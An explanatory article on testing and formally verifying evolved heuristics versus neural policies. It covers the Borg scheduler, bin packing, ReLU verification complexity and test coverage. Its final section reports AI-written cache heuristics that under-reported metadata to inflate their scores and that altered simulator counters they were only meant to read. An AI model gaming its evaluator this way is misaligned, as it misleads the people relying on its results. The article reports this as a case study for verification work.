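# Testing and formally verifying short evolved programs compared with neural policies

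## What is being compared, and what counts as assurance?

A scheduler in a data centre decides which machine runs the next task. A cache decides which stored item to throw out when it is full, and a controller decides how far to open a valve. Each follows a policy, which is a rule that takes in what the system can observe and returns an action. Engineers have mostly written these rules by hand. They call them heuristics because the rules tend to work well but are not guaranteed to find the best answer.

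Two kinds of automation can now replace the hand-written rule. One trains a neural network, called a *neural policy*, to map observations to actions. In the other, a language model repeatedly rewrites the rule's source code and an automatic scorer keeps the better versions, which produces an *evolved program*. Some evolved programs fit on half a page. Whether that makes them easier to trust depends on what someone wants to establish about them and on the method used, such as a batch of tests or a mathematical proof that covers every input (formal verification).

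### Two ways to automate one job

Suppose a task needs two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, and several machines have room for it. A careless choice of machine can use up that machine's memory while half of its processors are idle, and later tasks cannot use those processors without memory. Computer scientists treat this as a form of bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few bins as possible. Finding the best packing is intractable for large cases, so real schedulers use heuristics.

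*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) applies a neural policy to a closely related task. The system, Decima, chooses which stage of which data-processing job to run next and how many workers each job gets. It learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator. At each scheduling event the network receives the state of the cluster (the waiting jobs, their internal dependencies and the workers) and outputs an action. The simulator applies the action and returns a reward, a number that reflects the goal of finishing jobs quickly, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase it. An untrained policy schedules so poorly that a continuous stream of jobs would create a huge backlog, so Mao and colleagues began with short episodes and lengthened them. On a 25-node cluster, Decima cut average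 job completion time by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned heuristics. The trained policy is an array of numerical weights, so an engineer cannot point to a line in it as the rule for short jobs.

The evolved program comes from a different loop, called FunSearch. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, introduced it in December 2023. The user writes an evaluator, which scores candidate programs, and a skeleton, the fixed code around the part that evolves. For bin packing, the skeleton takes each item as it arrives, lists the bins with room for it, calls a small function to score those bins, and puts the item in the bin with the highest score. Only the small function evolves. In each round, FunSearch draws two earlier versions from a database, favouring high-scoring and short ones, and prompts a language model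 to write the next version. The evaluator runs the result on a set of packing problems. It discards programs that exceed the time or memory limit or give invalid output, and stores the others with their scores. The database keeps several separate populations, called islands, and occasionally replaces the programs in the weakest half of the islands with copies of good programs from the other half. A run took about a million samples from the model.

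The evolved heuristic used fewer bins than best fit, the standard rule of choosing the fullest bin that still has room, at least on the chosen benchmarks. On simulated problems with 100,000 items, the evolved heuristic used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, while best fit used 3.79% more. The gap was much narrower on the smallest benchmark set, where the evolved heuristic used 5.30% more and best fit 5.81% more.

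AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, FunSearch evolved one Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any language, and needs thousands of model samples instead of millions. The language model usually proposes edits to existing code, and candidates go through increasingly difficult test sets, so weak ones are eliminated early. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve among the open-source versions. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, and users need to supply only a seed program and an evaluator, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*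 (2026) reports uses inside Google that include cache replacement policies and the rules by which the Spanner database compacts its storage.

### The Borg heuristic

The best-known evolved program in service is a scoring function for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines across Google's data centres. It is seven lines long. Write c for the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the task would take up, and m for the same share of its free memory. The function returns

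score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, weighing it among other objectives. Take the task above, with its two cores and 8 gigabytes. A machine with 8 free cores and 32 free gigabytes gives c = m = 0.25 and a score of −2.5. One with 4 free cores and 64 free gigabytes gives c = 0.5 and m = 0.125, and the score drops to −4.875, because the task would eat up scarce cores and leave behind memory that few later tasks could use. The two ratio terms penalise imbalance. Anyone with a pencil can work this out, and nobody can do the same with Decima's weights.

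The search began from the scoring function already in production and took its feedback from a simulator loaded with historical snapshots of Google's workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning heuristic on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, and rolled it out to the entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the heuristic recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 it had been in production for over a year. In its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind also credits the code with "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". Novikov and colleagues say they chose it over a deep reinforcement learning approach for these qualities and its better performance, but their account of the scheduler has no figures for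 the rejected network.

None of those four qualities is a proof. Three describe how convenient the code is for engineers. Predictability comes closest to an assurance, but the company gives no definition or measurement of it. Novikov and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the scheduling decisions are "effectively correct by construction". They justify this soundly by noting that the heuristic only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. But this guarantee comes from Borg and would apply equally to a neural network that scored the same list of machines, so it isn't a reason to prefer code over networks.

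The 0.7% is also a measurement. It is a good one because it comes from the live fleet, but it covers only the workloads Google ran in that period. The word "verify" can make such a measurement sound like a proof. Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as a system that "verifies, runs and scores" its programs, and for some mathematical problems the evaluator does verify the result. When FunSearch looked for cap sets (collections of points with no three on a line), the evaluator checked every finished set, so the record set of 512 points in eight dimensions is proven to be a cap set, however odd the code that built it. A scheduler's evaluator can only replay a sample of workloads and report an average.

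An average can hide the cases where a heuristic does poorly. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) analyses two of FunSearch's heuristics. The first, c12, came from a search on 20 training problems of 120 items each. It beats best fit by about 2% on problems with 500 items but does worse than best fit on problems with fewer than 90. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested five heuristics written by language models on a much wider range of packing problems. According to Herrmann and Pallez's summary, many of them did poorly outside a narrow cluster of cases.

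Herrmann and Pallez call the heuristics "largely opaque even to domain experts". The first, c12, is a list of eleven conditions, several of which never affect the outcome. The second, c14, subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. At that line, Herrmann and Pallez stopped trying to understand the code by reading it and ran experiments instead. Even when a program is short enough to read in full, a reader may not know what it will do, let alone have proved it.

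### From a test to a proof

There are roughly four grades of evidence that a policy behaves as intended. The weakest is an example test, which runs the policy on a few chosen inputs and compares the outputs with known right answers. A randomised test uses thousands or millions of generated inputs instead. In property-based testing, the tester states a property and a tool checks it on every generated input. Fuzzing steers the generator towards unusual inputs, often by tracking which parts of the code have run so far. Random tests find many faults, but a million of them will usually miss a fault that affects one input in a billion.

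An exhaustive check runs a program on every possible input, so it is conclusive, but it is feasible only when there are few inputs. For c12, item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100 and the space left in a bin is a whole number from 0 to 150. A laptop can score all 12,231 pairs in well under a second. The Borg function takes four numbers, and if each is a 64-bit number, there are 2^256 combinations, which is too many for any computer to check.

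A proof covers all inputs without running the program on each one. The Borg function has a short proof that the exact score is always below −2, because m/c and c/m add up to at least 2 for any positive c and m. Larger programs need tools such as symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols in place of values and turns each path through the code into a logical formula. An SMT solver (an automatic decision procedure for formulas over numbers and logic) then tries to settle the formula. For networks, the basic tool is bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the layers to get a guaranteed range of outputs. AlphaEvolve's rewrite of low-level code for attention, a core computation in language models, involved two of the four grades of assurance. The search compared every edit with the original on random inputs, and human experts afterwards confirmed that the final version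 was correct for all possible inputs.

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the policy must or must not do. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) splits it into a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) combines the two in one formula: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds. The formula has the same form whether f is a network or a program.

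The guarantee depends heavily on the precondition. Herrmann and Pallez show from the code that c12 never picks a bin that would keep between 7 and 21 units free. This holds because an empty bin of size 150 is always available and no item is larger than 100. If an item had size 135, even an empty bin would keep only 15 units free, so the claim would fail. The Borg function, as published in Python, divides by zero if a task requests no processor time. Presumably Borg never passes it such a task, but that is an assumption about Borg, so the specification should state that every request is positive. People also get specifications wrong. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) repeated an earlier verification of Aurora, a neural controller for network congestion, got a different result, and attributed the difference to a property the earlier work had encoded incorrectly.

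A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, and a complete one always finishes with either a proof or a counterexample. Usage varies a little. The definition of soundness in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires every reported counterexample to be genuine, while *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) counts false alarms as a failure of completeness. In the worst case, completeness requires exhaustive search. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) explains that incomplete methods handle larger networks but sometimes fail to prove a true property. A "not proved" result from an incomplete method is therefore not evidence of a fault.

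Two further distinctions concern time. A program is partially correct if every answer it gives meets the specification, so a program that loops forever is partially correct for any specification. Total correctness also requires that the program always finishes. This difference matters for code with loops but hardly at all for a standard feed-forward network, which stops after a fixed number of operations. The second distinction is between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and progress properties (also called liveness properties), which require that something good eventually happens. "No machine ever receives more work than it can hold" is a safety property, and a single placement that overloads a machine is enough to refute it. "Every job eventually runs" is a progress property, and no finite log can refute it because a waiting job might still run later.

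### Four kinds of property

People who say a scheduler or cache is "verified" can mean very different things, and most of the confusion clears up once they name the property that was verified.

*Execution safety* concerns whether code runs safely, regardless of how good its decisions are. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) define it in *VULCAN* as proven freedom from failures such as crashes, memory errors, leaks and non-termination. They require proof because ordinary testing missed a memory bug in one of their cache heuristics written by a language model, and they use a restricted language that rules out such failures. A feed-forward network starts with an advantage on this property because it is a fixed sequence of arithmetic with no pointers or loops of its own, so nearly all of the risk is in the library that runs it.

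*Limits on a single decision* relate one input to one output. For example, the scheduler never picks a machine without room, or the valve never opens past 80%. The bound of −2 on the Borg score and the gap in c12's choices are also in this category. Surrounding code can often enforce such a limit by filtering the options beforehand, as Borg does.

*Relations between decisions* compare the policy's outputs on two or more inputs. The standard example is monotonicity, the requirement that raising some input never lowers the output. The Borg function is not monotonic in free memory. If only the free memory of the first machine described above rises, from 32 to 128 gigabytes, its score falls from −2.5 to about −4.6, because it now has too much free memory relative to its free cores. That looks like the intended behaviour, so monotonicity in memory would be the wrong property to prove. The score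 does rise when free cores and free memory grow in the same proportion, since c and m both shrink while their ratios stay the same. Testing one decision at a time cannot detect violations of relations like these. Tools for networks also have limited support for this kind of property. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that the common query format handles one network at a time and so cannot express a property that spans several.

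*Behaviour over time* concerns the policy and its environment over a whole run. For example, whether a large job can wait forever depends on which jobs arrive, when machines free up, and what else Borg takes into account, so it can't be determined from the seven lines of the Borg function alone. Proving such a property (closed-loop verification) requires a model of the environment, and the proof is only as reliable as that model, for programs and networks alike. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attempts this for DeepRM, a neural scheduler of computing resources. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, uses bounded model checking, which examines every possible run up to a fixed number of steps. It also uses invariants, conditions that hold at the start and that every step preserves, which can cover runs of any length.

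## Is code easier to verify than a network in theory?

In theory, code in general is harder to verify than a standard feed-forward network. No algorithm can verify every program in an ordinary programming language, while one exists for these networks and always finishes, though it may take too long to be practical. Researchers who write policies as code still often give verification as one of their reasons. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) describe such policies as easier to read, interpret and verify, and call the verification of big neural networks "computationally infeasible". Short programs without open-ended loops pose the same kind of problem as networks, and a half-page heuristic differs from a network mostly in the size of that problem.

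### Why no tool can check every program

One property that limits a single decision is that a scheduler never picks a machine without room. No tool can check this correctly for every scheduler that someone might write, because of the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program D that reads another program's source code and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own source. D then loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "loops". When D runs on its own source, either answer about D is wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

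In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property of what the program computes that some programs have and others lack. This excludes properties of the source text, such as whether it contains an "if", which anyone can check. For any program A and input i, we can write a scheduler that first runs A on i, ignores the result, and then picks a full machine. This scheduler breaks the rule exactly when A stops on i, because if A runs forever, the scheduler never picks a machine. A tool that could check the rule for every scheduler would therefore solve the halting problem.

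Rice's theorem applies to tools that must handle every program, and many individual programs are easy to verify. A tool can give up on some programs, require the programmer to supply hints, or accept only a restricted language, as Dwivedula and colleagues do for their cache heuristics. A real computer also has finite memory, so a tool could in principle step through every state the machine can be in, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, which is far too many to check in practice.

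### Why a network leaves a finite problem

Neural policies are usually built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier for networks of this type. It checks *reachability*, which is whether any input that meets one set of linear constraints produces an output that meets another. To prove that a valve never opens past 80%, an engineer enters "past 80%" as the output constraint, and the proof succeeds if no allowed input produces such an output.

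An algorithm can always settle this by trying every combination of neuron settings, where each neuron is either active (passing its sum on) or inactive (returning zero). Fixing the settings turns the network into one linear function, and the inputs that produce those settings are the ones that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Finding an input that satisfies such a list is linear programming, which takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n combinations of settings, so the search is slow but guaranteed to finish.

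Katz and colleagues also gave a proof that reachability is NP-complete. Part of the proof must show that reachability is in NP, which means that every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. They proposed the offending input as this evidence. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that the argument doesn't rule out an input that needs an enormous number of digits. They instead use the list of active and inactive neurons as evidence. Checking it takes one linear program, and a standard result about linear programs then shows that an input of manageable length exists.

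The other half, NP-hardness, shows that reachability is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate that clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts holds and 0 if none does. The network adds up the results for all m clauses, so its output can reach m if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

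There is a catch, because a network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, which is neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added neurons meant to force every input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange show that every value between 0 and 1 gets through. Their replacement computes |x − 1/2| − 1/2 with two ReLUs, and this is zero only at 0 and 1. (Katz and colleagues repaired their own construction in a later version.)

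Reachability remains hard to decide even for simple networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the conference paper that Sälzer and Lange later expanded, shows that the problem is NP-hard with just one hidden layer. The expanded version adds that it is still NP-hard with a single output. A separate construction shows hardness when the weights and constants are limited to one negative value, one positive value, and zero. If the number of ReLUs is capped at a fixed value, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs no longer grows.

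NP-completeness describes the worst case. On real networks, Katz and colleagues often found that once their tool had fixed about 10% of the ReLUs, the known input ranges determined the rest. Short evidence can prove a violation, but nobody knows how to give short evidence of safety for every safe network, and a verifier may have to rule out an exponential number of cases one by one.

The guarantee that the algorithm finishes applies only to single decisions. When a policy acts repeatedly in an environment, the two form a loop, and verification can become undecidable again. Shabadi and colleagues study worlds divided into regions, each of which allows movement only in certain directions, and ask whether any route leads from the start to a target. Earlier work had shown that this question is decidable in two dimensions but undecidable in three. The question does not involve a policy, so replacing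 a network with a program, or the reverse, would not make it easier.

### A neuron is an "if"

In code, one neuron of a scheduling network might look like this:

```
z = 0.7*cpu - 1.2*mem + 0.1
if z < 0:
    z = 0
```

Three hundred of these blocks in the right order make a 300-neuron network. A ReLU network is therefore a loop-free program with one conditional per neuron and only linear arithmetic, meaning it can add values and multiply them by constants but never multiply or divide one variable by another.

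Verifying short, loop-free programs that use only linear arithmetic and conditionals is NP-hard, because the networks in the 3SAT proof are programs of this type. It is also decidable by the method used for networks, which chooses a branch for each conditional, collects the resulting linear inequalities and solves a linear program. The same method handles a loop with a fixed maximum number of rounds once the tool has written out every round, although this makes the program longer. For limits on a single decision, verifying loop-free linear code is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks.

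Verifying programs and verifying networks can require different tools, even though both problems belong to the same class. Katz and colleagues gave general-purpose solvers eight simple queries about two real networks, with a limit of four hours each. Z3 and CVC4, two widely used SMT solvers, solved none, while Reluplex, which has special rules for ReLUs, solved all eight.

A ReLU network can be translated exactly into a program, but the reverse is not always possible. A conditional can make a program's output jump, for example from 50 to 90 when a queue grows past 40 jobs. A ReLU network's output is always continuous, so it can only approximate such a jump with a steep slope.

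### Counting the cases

If both problems have the same form, we can compare them by the number of cases to check. A program with eight two-way branches in sequence has at most 2^8 = 256 paths. At a millisecond per linear program, checking all of them takes about a quarter of a second. If the eight tests form an "else if" chain instead, there are only nine paths, because each input leaves the chain at the first test that succeeds.

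One example of a network to verify is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored neural networks as a replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and the resulting 45 small networks have become a standard test case for verifiers. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. That gives 2^300 combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 2 × 10^90, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

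The comparison of 256 with 10^90 is correct, but it greatly exaggerates the difference, because hardly any of those combinations can occur. The reason is geometric. With one input, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off at a single point on a line. Three such points cut the line into four intervals, so only four of the eight combinations are possible. With two inputs, each neuron switches along a straight line in a plane, and three lines make at most seven pieces. In general, each neuron in the first layer contributes a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the classical formula for the number of pieces that m hyperplanes in general position make in a space with n inputs:

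C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. If all 300 neurons were in one hidden layer, five inputs would allow about 2 × 10^10 combinations, 80 orders of magnitude below 2^300.

The ACAS Xu neurons are in six layers of 50, however, and this depth raises the limit on the number of pieces. Inside each piece that the first layer creates, the second layer's neurons are again linear in the original inputs, so they can cut that piece into at most 2.4 million smaller ones. Repeating this for all six layers gives a limit of about 1.8 × 10^38. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) state in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the limit grows as the width of a layer raised to the power of the product of the number of hidden layers and the number of inputs.

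The same geometry applies to programs. The table gives the number of combinations on paper and the ceiling once geometry is taken into account.

| Branches or neurons | Inputs | Combinations on paper | Geometric ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 linear tests on the raw inputs | 2 | 256 | 37 |
| 8 linear tests on the raw inputs | 4 | 256 | 163 |
| 300 ReLUs in one layer | 5 | 2 × 10^90 | 2 × 10^10 |
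| 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50 | 5 | 2 × 10^90 | 1.8 × 10^38 |

Typical deep networks seem to have far fewer regions than the maximum possible. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, under mild conditions, the average number of regions in networks with random weights has a bound that does not depend on depth. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. They did not test the ACAS Xu networks, but if the pattern carries over, each one has roughly 2 × 10^10 regions over its whole input space. Checking them at a millisecond each would take one processor core about 230 days, compared with the quarter of a second for the program.

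A property usually concerns only part of the input space, which further reduces the number of regions to check. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that checks ACAS Xu by moving from one region to its neighbours. For two of the tested properties, the method identified the violating networks after visiting a single region. For another, it found most of the violating networks within 10,000 regions. Proving that no violation exists takes longer, because the method must visit every region that the precondition covers. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) reports that its exact method failed to beat a rival tool on one ACAS Xu property because the precondition's large input range produced so many regions.

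Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that better algorithms cannot make low-dimensional networks easy to verify. They assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held conjecture that 3SAT needs exponential time in the worst case, and show that no algorithm can then do essentially better in the worst case than enumerating the network's regions. The exponent has to grow with the number of inputs. Even with one input, deciding whether a network ever gives a positive output remains NP-hard if its depth is unrestricted.

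### Which features matter

A very short program with one input can have many paths to check. Suppose a program takes a number x between 0 and 1 and runs the line x = abs(2*x − 1) ten times. The absolute value contains a conditional, and each round folds the interval in half and stretches it back to full length. After ten rounds there are 1,024 paths, all of which can occur. A program that compared the original x with ten different constants would have only 11. Both programs have one input and ten conditionals, and both fit on half a page. The folding program is harder to verify because each test depends on the result of the one before it, as happens between the layers of a deep network.

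The kind of arithmetic can matter as much as the number of branches. Google's Borg heuristic has no branches, but it divides one variable by another, so it isn't linear. The proof that its score stays below −2 takes one line of algebra, yet linear programming alone could not produce it. Decision procedures exist for formulas that multiply and divide real numbers, but their running time rises steeply with the number of variables. For whole numbers of unlimited size, multiplication makes the problem undecidable even without a loop. The problem is decidable for fixed-width integers because they have finitely many values, though usually far too many to try.

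The property being proved can multiply the cases. To prove a relation between two decisions, such as monotonicity, a verifier has to consider two runs at once. For the program with eight branches, 256 paths become 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of paths. Katz and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to prove that small changes to the input never change a network's output much, anywhere in the input space. That proof needs two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and they completed it only for small networks.

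Whether a policy is code or a network predicts rather little about how hard a proof will be. Better predictors are the number of branches, whether later tests depend on earlier results, the number of inputs, and whether the arithmetic is linear. Short evolved programs can do well on all four, but being written as code does not guarantee it.

### Where networks have the advantage

Execution safety is easier to check for a feed-forward network than for a program, because the network has no loops or memory management of its own. Its running time is also predictable. If a scheduler must decide within 50 microseconds, an engineer can work out in advance how long one pass will take, whereas a program with a data-dependent loop needs a separate argument that it will finish in time.

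Networks also have gradients, which can guide a search for violations. Suppose the property is that a valve never opens past 80%, and some input opens it to 62%. The method that trains networks can also compute how the output responds to a small change in each input. A search can use this to nudge the inputs in the direction that opens the valve further, and repeat until it passes 80% or the search gets stuck. If it gets stuck, a violation may still exist elsewhere, but the search takes little compute and is often worth trying before attempting a proof.

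Gradients also help with proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses them to tighten its guaranteed output ranges. A badly chosen gradient step makes the range looser but never invalid. α,β-CROWN combines this method with branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately.

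Code with jumps gives a gradient search much less information. If a rule returns 90 when the queue is longer than 40 jobs and 50 otherwise, the slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so a search that starts at 10 jobs has no gradient to follow. In this case, however, the source code states the condition, and an SMT solver can use it to find a queue of 41 jobs immediately.

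## What can testing show, and what does it miss?

A test runs a policy on one input and checks the result. This works the same way for half a page of code as for a network with a million weights, and it needs no mathematical model of either. Testing finds most ordinary faults with little effort, but it can't rule out a fault on an input that nobody tried. Code has an advantage, mostly outside the test itself, because a tool can list the branches that the tests never ran, and an engineer with a failing input can usually find the faulty line and change it.

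### Testing a small scheduler

The Python function below places a task on one of four machines. It takes the memory the task needs, the free memory on each machine (both in gigabytes) and the number of waiting tasks.

```
def pick(need, free, waiting):
    if waiting > 990:
        if need > 95:
            return free.index(max(free))
    fits = [i for i in range(4) if free[i] >= need]
    if not fits:
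        return None
    return min(fits, key=lambda i: free[i])
```

The last four lines are the best-fit rule from bin packing, and they return no machine if the task fits nowhere. The lines above them are a shortcut of the kind an automated search might add. When the queue is long and the task is large, the shortcut picks the emptiest machine without checking that it has room, which is a fault. The property to test applies to each decision separately, and it is that the function must never return a machine with less free memory than the task needs.

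A unit test checks one input against a known answer. If a task needs 8 gigabytes and the machines have 4, 16, 32 and 64 free, the function should pick the machine with 16. If the task needs 80, it should pick none. The function passes both tests, but a coverage tool, which records the branches that run, shows that neither test entered the shortcut. The engineer adds two tests with 995 tasks waiting. One uses a small task, and the other uses a 97-gigabyte task and a machine with 128 gigabytes free. Both pass. The tests now cover every branch but still miss the fault, because a branch can work on one input and fail on another.

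Property-based testing, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised with their tool QuickCheck in 2000, checks the property on random inputs. Suppose the tool draws tasks of 1 to 100 gigabytes, free memory of 0 to 128 and queues of 0 to 999 tasks, with every value equally likely. About 1 input in 6,700 then breaks the property, so 200 inputs will probably miss the fault and 50,000 will almost certainly find it. After a failure, the tool shrinks the input by trying simpler values for as long as the property still fails. Here it would end with a 96-gigabyte task, 991 tasks waiting and four machines with nothing free. The first two numbers are each one above a constant in the code, so the engineer can use them to find the shortcut quickly.

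A random draw has to produce a long queue, a large task and a lack of room all at once. A coverage-guided fuzzer can get there in stages. It keeps a pool of inputs, changes one at random, and adds the changed version to the pool if it runs a branch that no earlier input ran. If each change redraws one of the function's three arguments, about 1 change in 330 produces a queue longer than 990, and the fuzzer keeps that input because it reaches a new branch. Some later changes start from that input and only need to produce a large task. The whole search typically takes several hundred runs instead of 6,700. The gap widens with every nested condition, because the fuzzer's total is the sum of the runs for each stage, while the number of random draws needed multiplies with each condition. The engineer still has to supply the property, because without one a fuzzer detects only crashes and hangs,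 and this fault causes neither.

### What carries over to a network

If a neural policy that takes the same six numbers replaces the function, the unit tests, the property-based tests and the shrinking of failing inputs all work without change.

Code coverage is of no use for testing a standard feed-forward network, because the network performs the same operations on every input, so a single test runs all of its code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed a substitute called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Their tool looked for inputs that both raised this share and made several networks trained for the same job disagree, and it found thousands of errors. Other researchers soon proposed finer measures, such as dividing each neuron's usual output range into sections and counting how many the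 tests reach.

The analogy with code turned out to be weak. A branch separates cases that the program treats differently, so running it usually tests a distinct behaviour, while a single neuron rarely corresponds to one. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by generating test inputs that raised neuron coverage. The higher-coverage test sets found fewer defects, and their inputs looked less natural. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence of thorough testing. High branch coverage doesn't prove that testing was thorough either, as the scheduler shows, but a branch that no test has run is a definite gap that someone can close.

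Code has a clearer advantage once a test has failed. A debugger can step through the scheduler on the failing input and stop at the line that returned the wrong machine. The engineer then adds a check for room or deletes the shortcut. Inputs with 990 or fewer waiting tasks never reach the changed lines, so earlier test results for them still hold. A network has no faulty line to correct, so the usual repair is to add the failing input to the training data and train further, which adjusts weights that every decision uses. This may fix the failure but cause others, so the engineer has to repeat all the tests.

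Two things narrow this advantage. First, a filter that removes machines without room, like the one in Borg, would fix this particular fault in a neural network just as well. Second, poor solution quality is much harder to trace to a line of code than a violated limit. If a heuristic as opaque as FunSearch's c14 packed badly, an engineer would not know which line to change.

### How much a clean test run proves

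If a policy fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes on all of N independent random inputs is (1 − p)^N. When it does pass on all N, the 95% confidence upper limit on its failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that limit is about 3/N for reasonably large N.

Two hundred clean tests therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.5%. The scheduler above fails on about 0.015% of inputs, so 200 random tests miss its fault 97% of the time. Tests also missed a violation in the steel-rolling audit described in the next section.

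Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Regulators therefore look at how a manufacturer designs and reviews its software. For the most critical code, the industry standard DO-178C also requires a strict form of branch coverage, in which the tests show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision.

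A short program can be tested many times quickly. If a compiled version of the scheduler takes a microsecond per decision, 3 billion tests take 50 minutes. The main obstacle is that the limit of 3/N holds only for the distribution that the inputs came from. The tests above drew every queue length from 0 to 999 with equal probability. If the real queue stays above 990 every Monday morning, the scheduler will fail on about 1.7% of tasks during those hours, more than a hundred times its average rate. Evenly spread tests would estimate only the average rate, however many were run.

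The tests used to select an evolved program are also not independent of it. A program that fails on 1.5% of inputs has a 5% chance of passing 200 tests. If a search produces 1,000 such programs, about 50 will pass by luck, and the search will keep those. Tests that the evaluator used during the search therefore can't support the 3/N limit. The final program needs new tests, like the recent workloads on which Novikov and colleagues tried the Borg heuristic. A network tested on its training inputs has the same problem.

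Techniques for estimating rare failures push random inputs towards failure and then correct for the resulting bias, which takes far fewer runs than waiting for a failure to turn up. Earlier work applied such techniques to classifiers without looking inside them. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the network's gradients to make the estimate more efficient. Code with jumps often lacks gradients that could guide the estimate in this way, so networks have one statistical advantage over it.

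### What the tests of an evolved cache missed

The scheduler's fault is a made-up example, but Dwivedula and colleagues found real faults when they let a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write complete cache heuristics with almost no restrictions. The heuristics could manage their own memory and call any part of libCacheSim, a cache simulator. The evaluator compiled each heuristic and scored it on ten recorded workloads.

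The evolutionary loop first ran for fifty iterations. libCacheSim requires every heuristic to report how many bytes of metadata it keeps per stored object, so that the metadata counts towards the cache's size. Several heuristics, including the best one, reported 16 bytes but used up to 40. (According to the appendix, all fifty under-reported.) The simulator therefore let them keep more objects than the cache could hold, which inflated their scores.

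They then gave the job to Claude Code, a coding agent that could read the simulator's source and run its own experiments. It produced ten heuristics, at about $3.20 and 11 to 28 minutes each. Four of them altered counters inside the simulator that a heuristic may only read. The second-ranked heuristic contained a double free, which releases the same piece of memory twice and can crash a program or corrupt its data. In libCacheSim, evict() chooses an object and removes it, while remove() deletes an object that the caller names. The fault was in remove(), which the evaluator never called. The main text and the appendix also give different figures for how much these heuristics improved on a simple first-in, first-out cache (0.2% to 23% in one, 36.4% to 46.8% in the other), so the exact gains deserve little weight.

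The tests missed the double free because none of them ran the faulty code. More runs through evict() would not have helped, but a coverage report would have listed remove() as untested. A property-based test that mixed random insertions, evictions and removals, run with a memory checker, would probably have triggered the fault.

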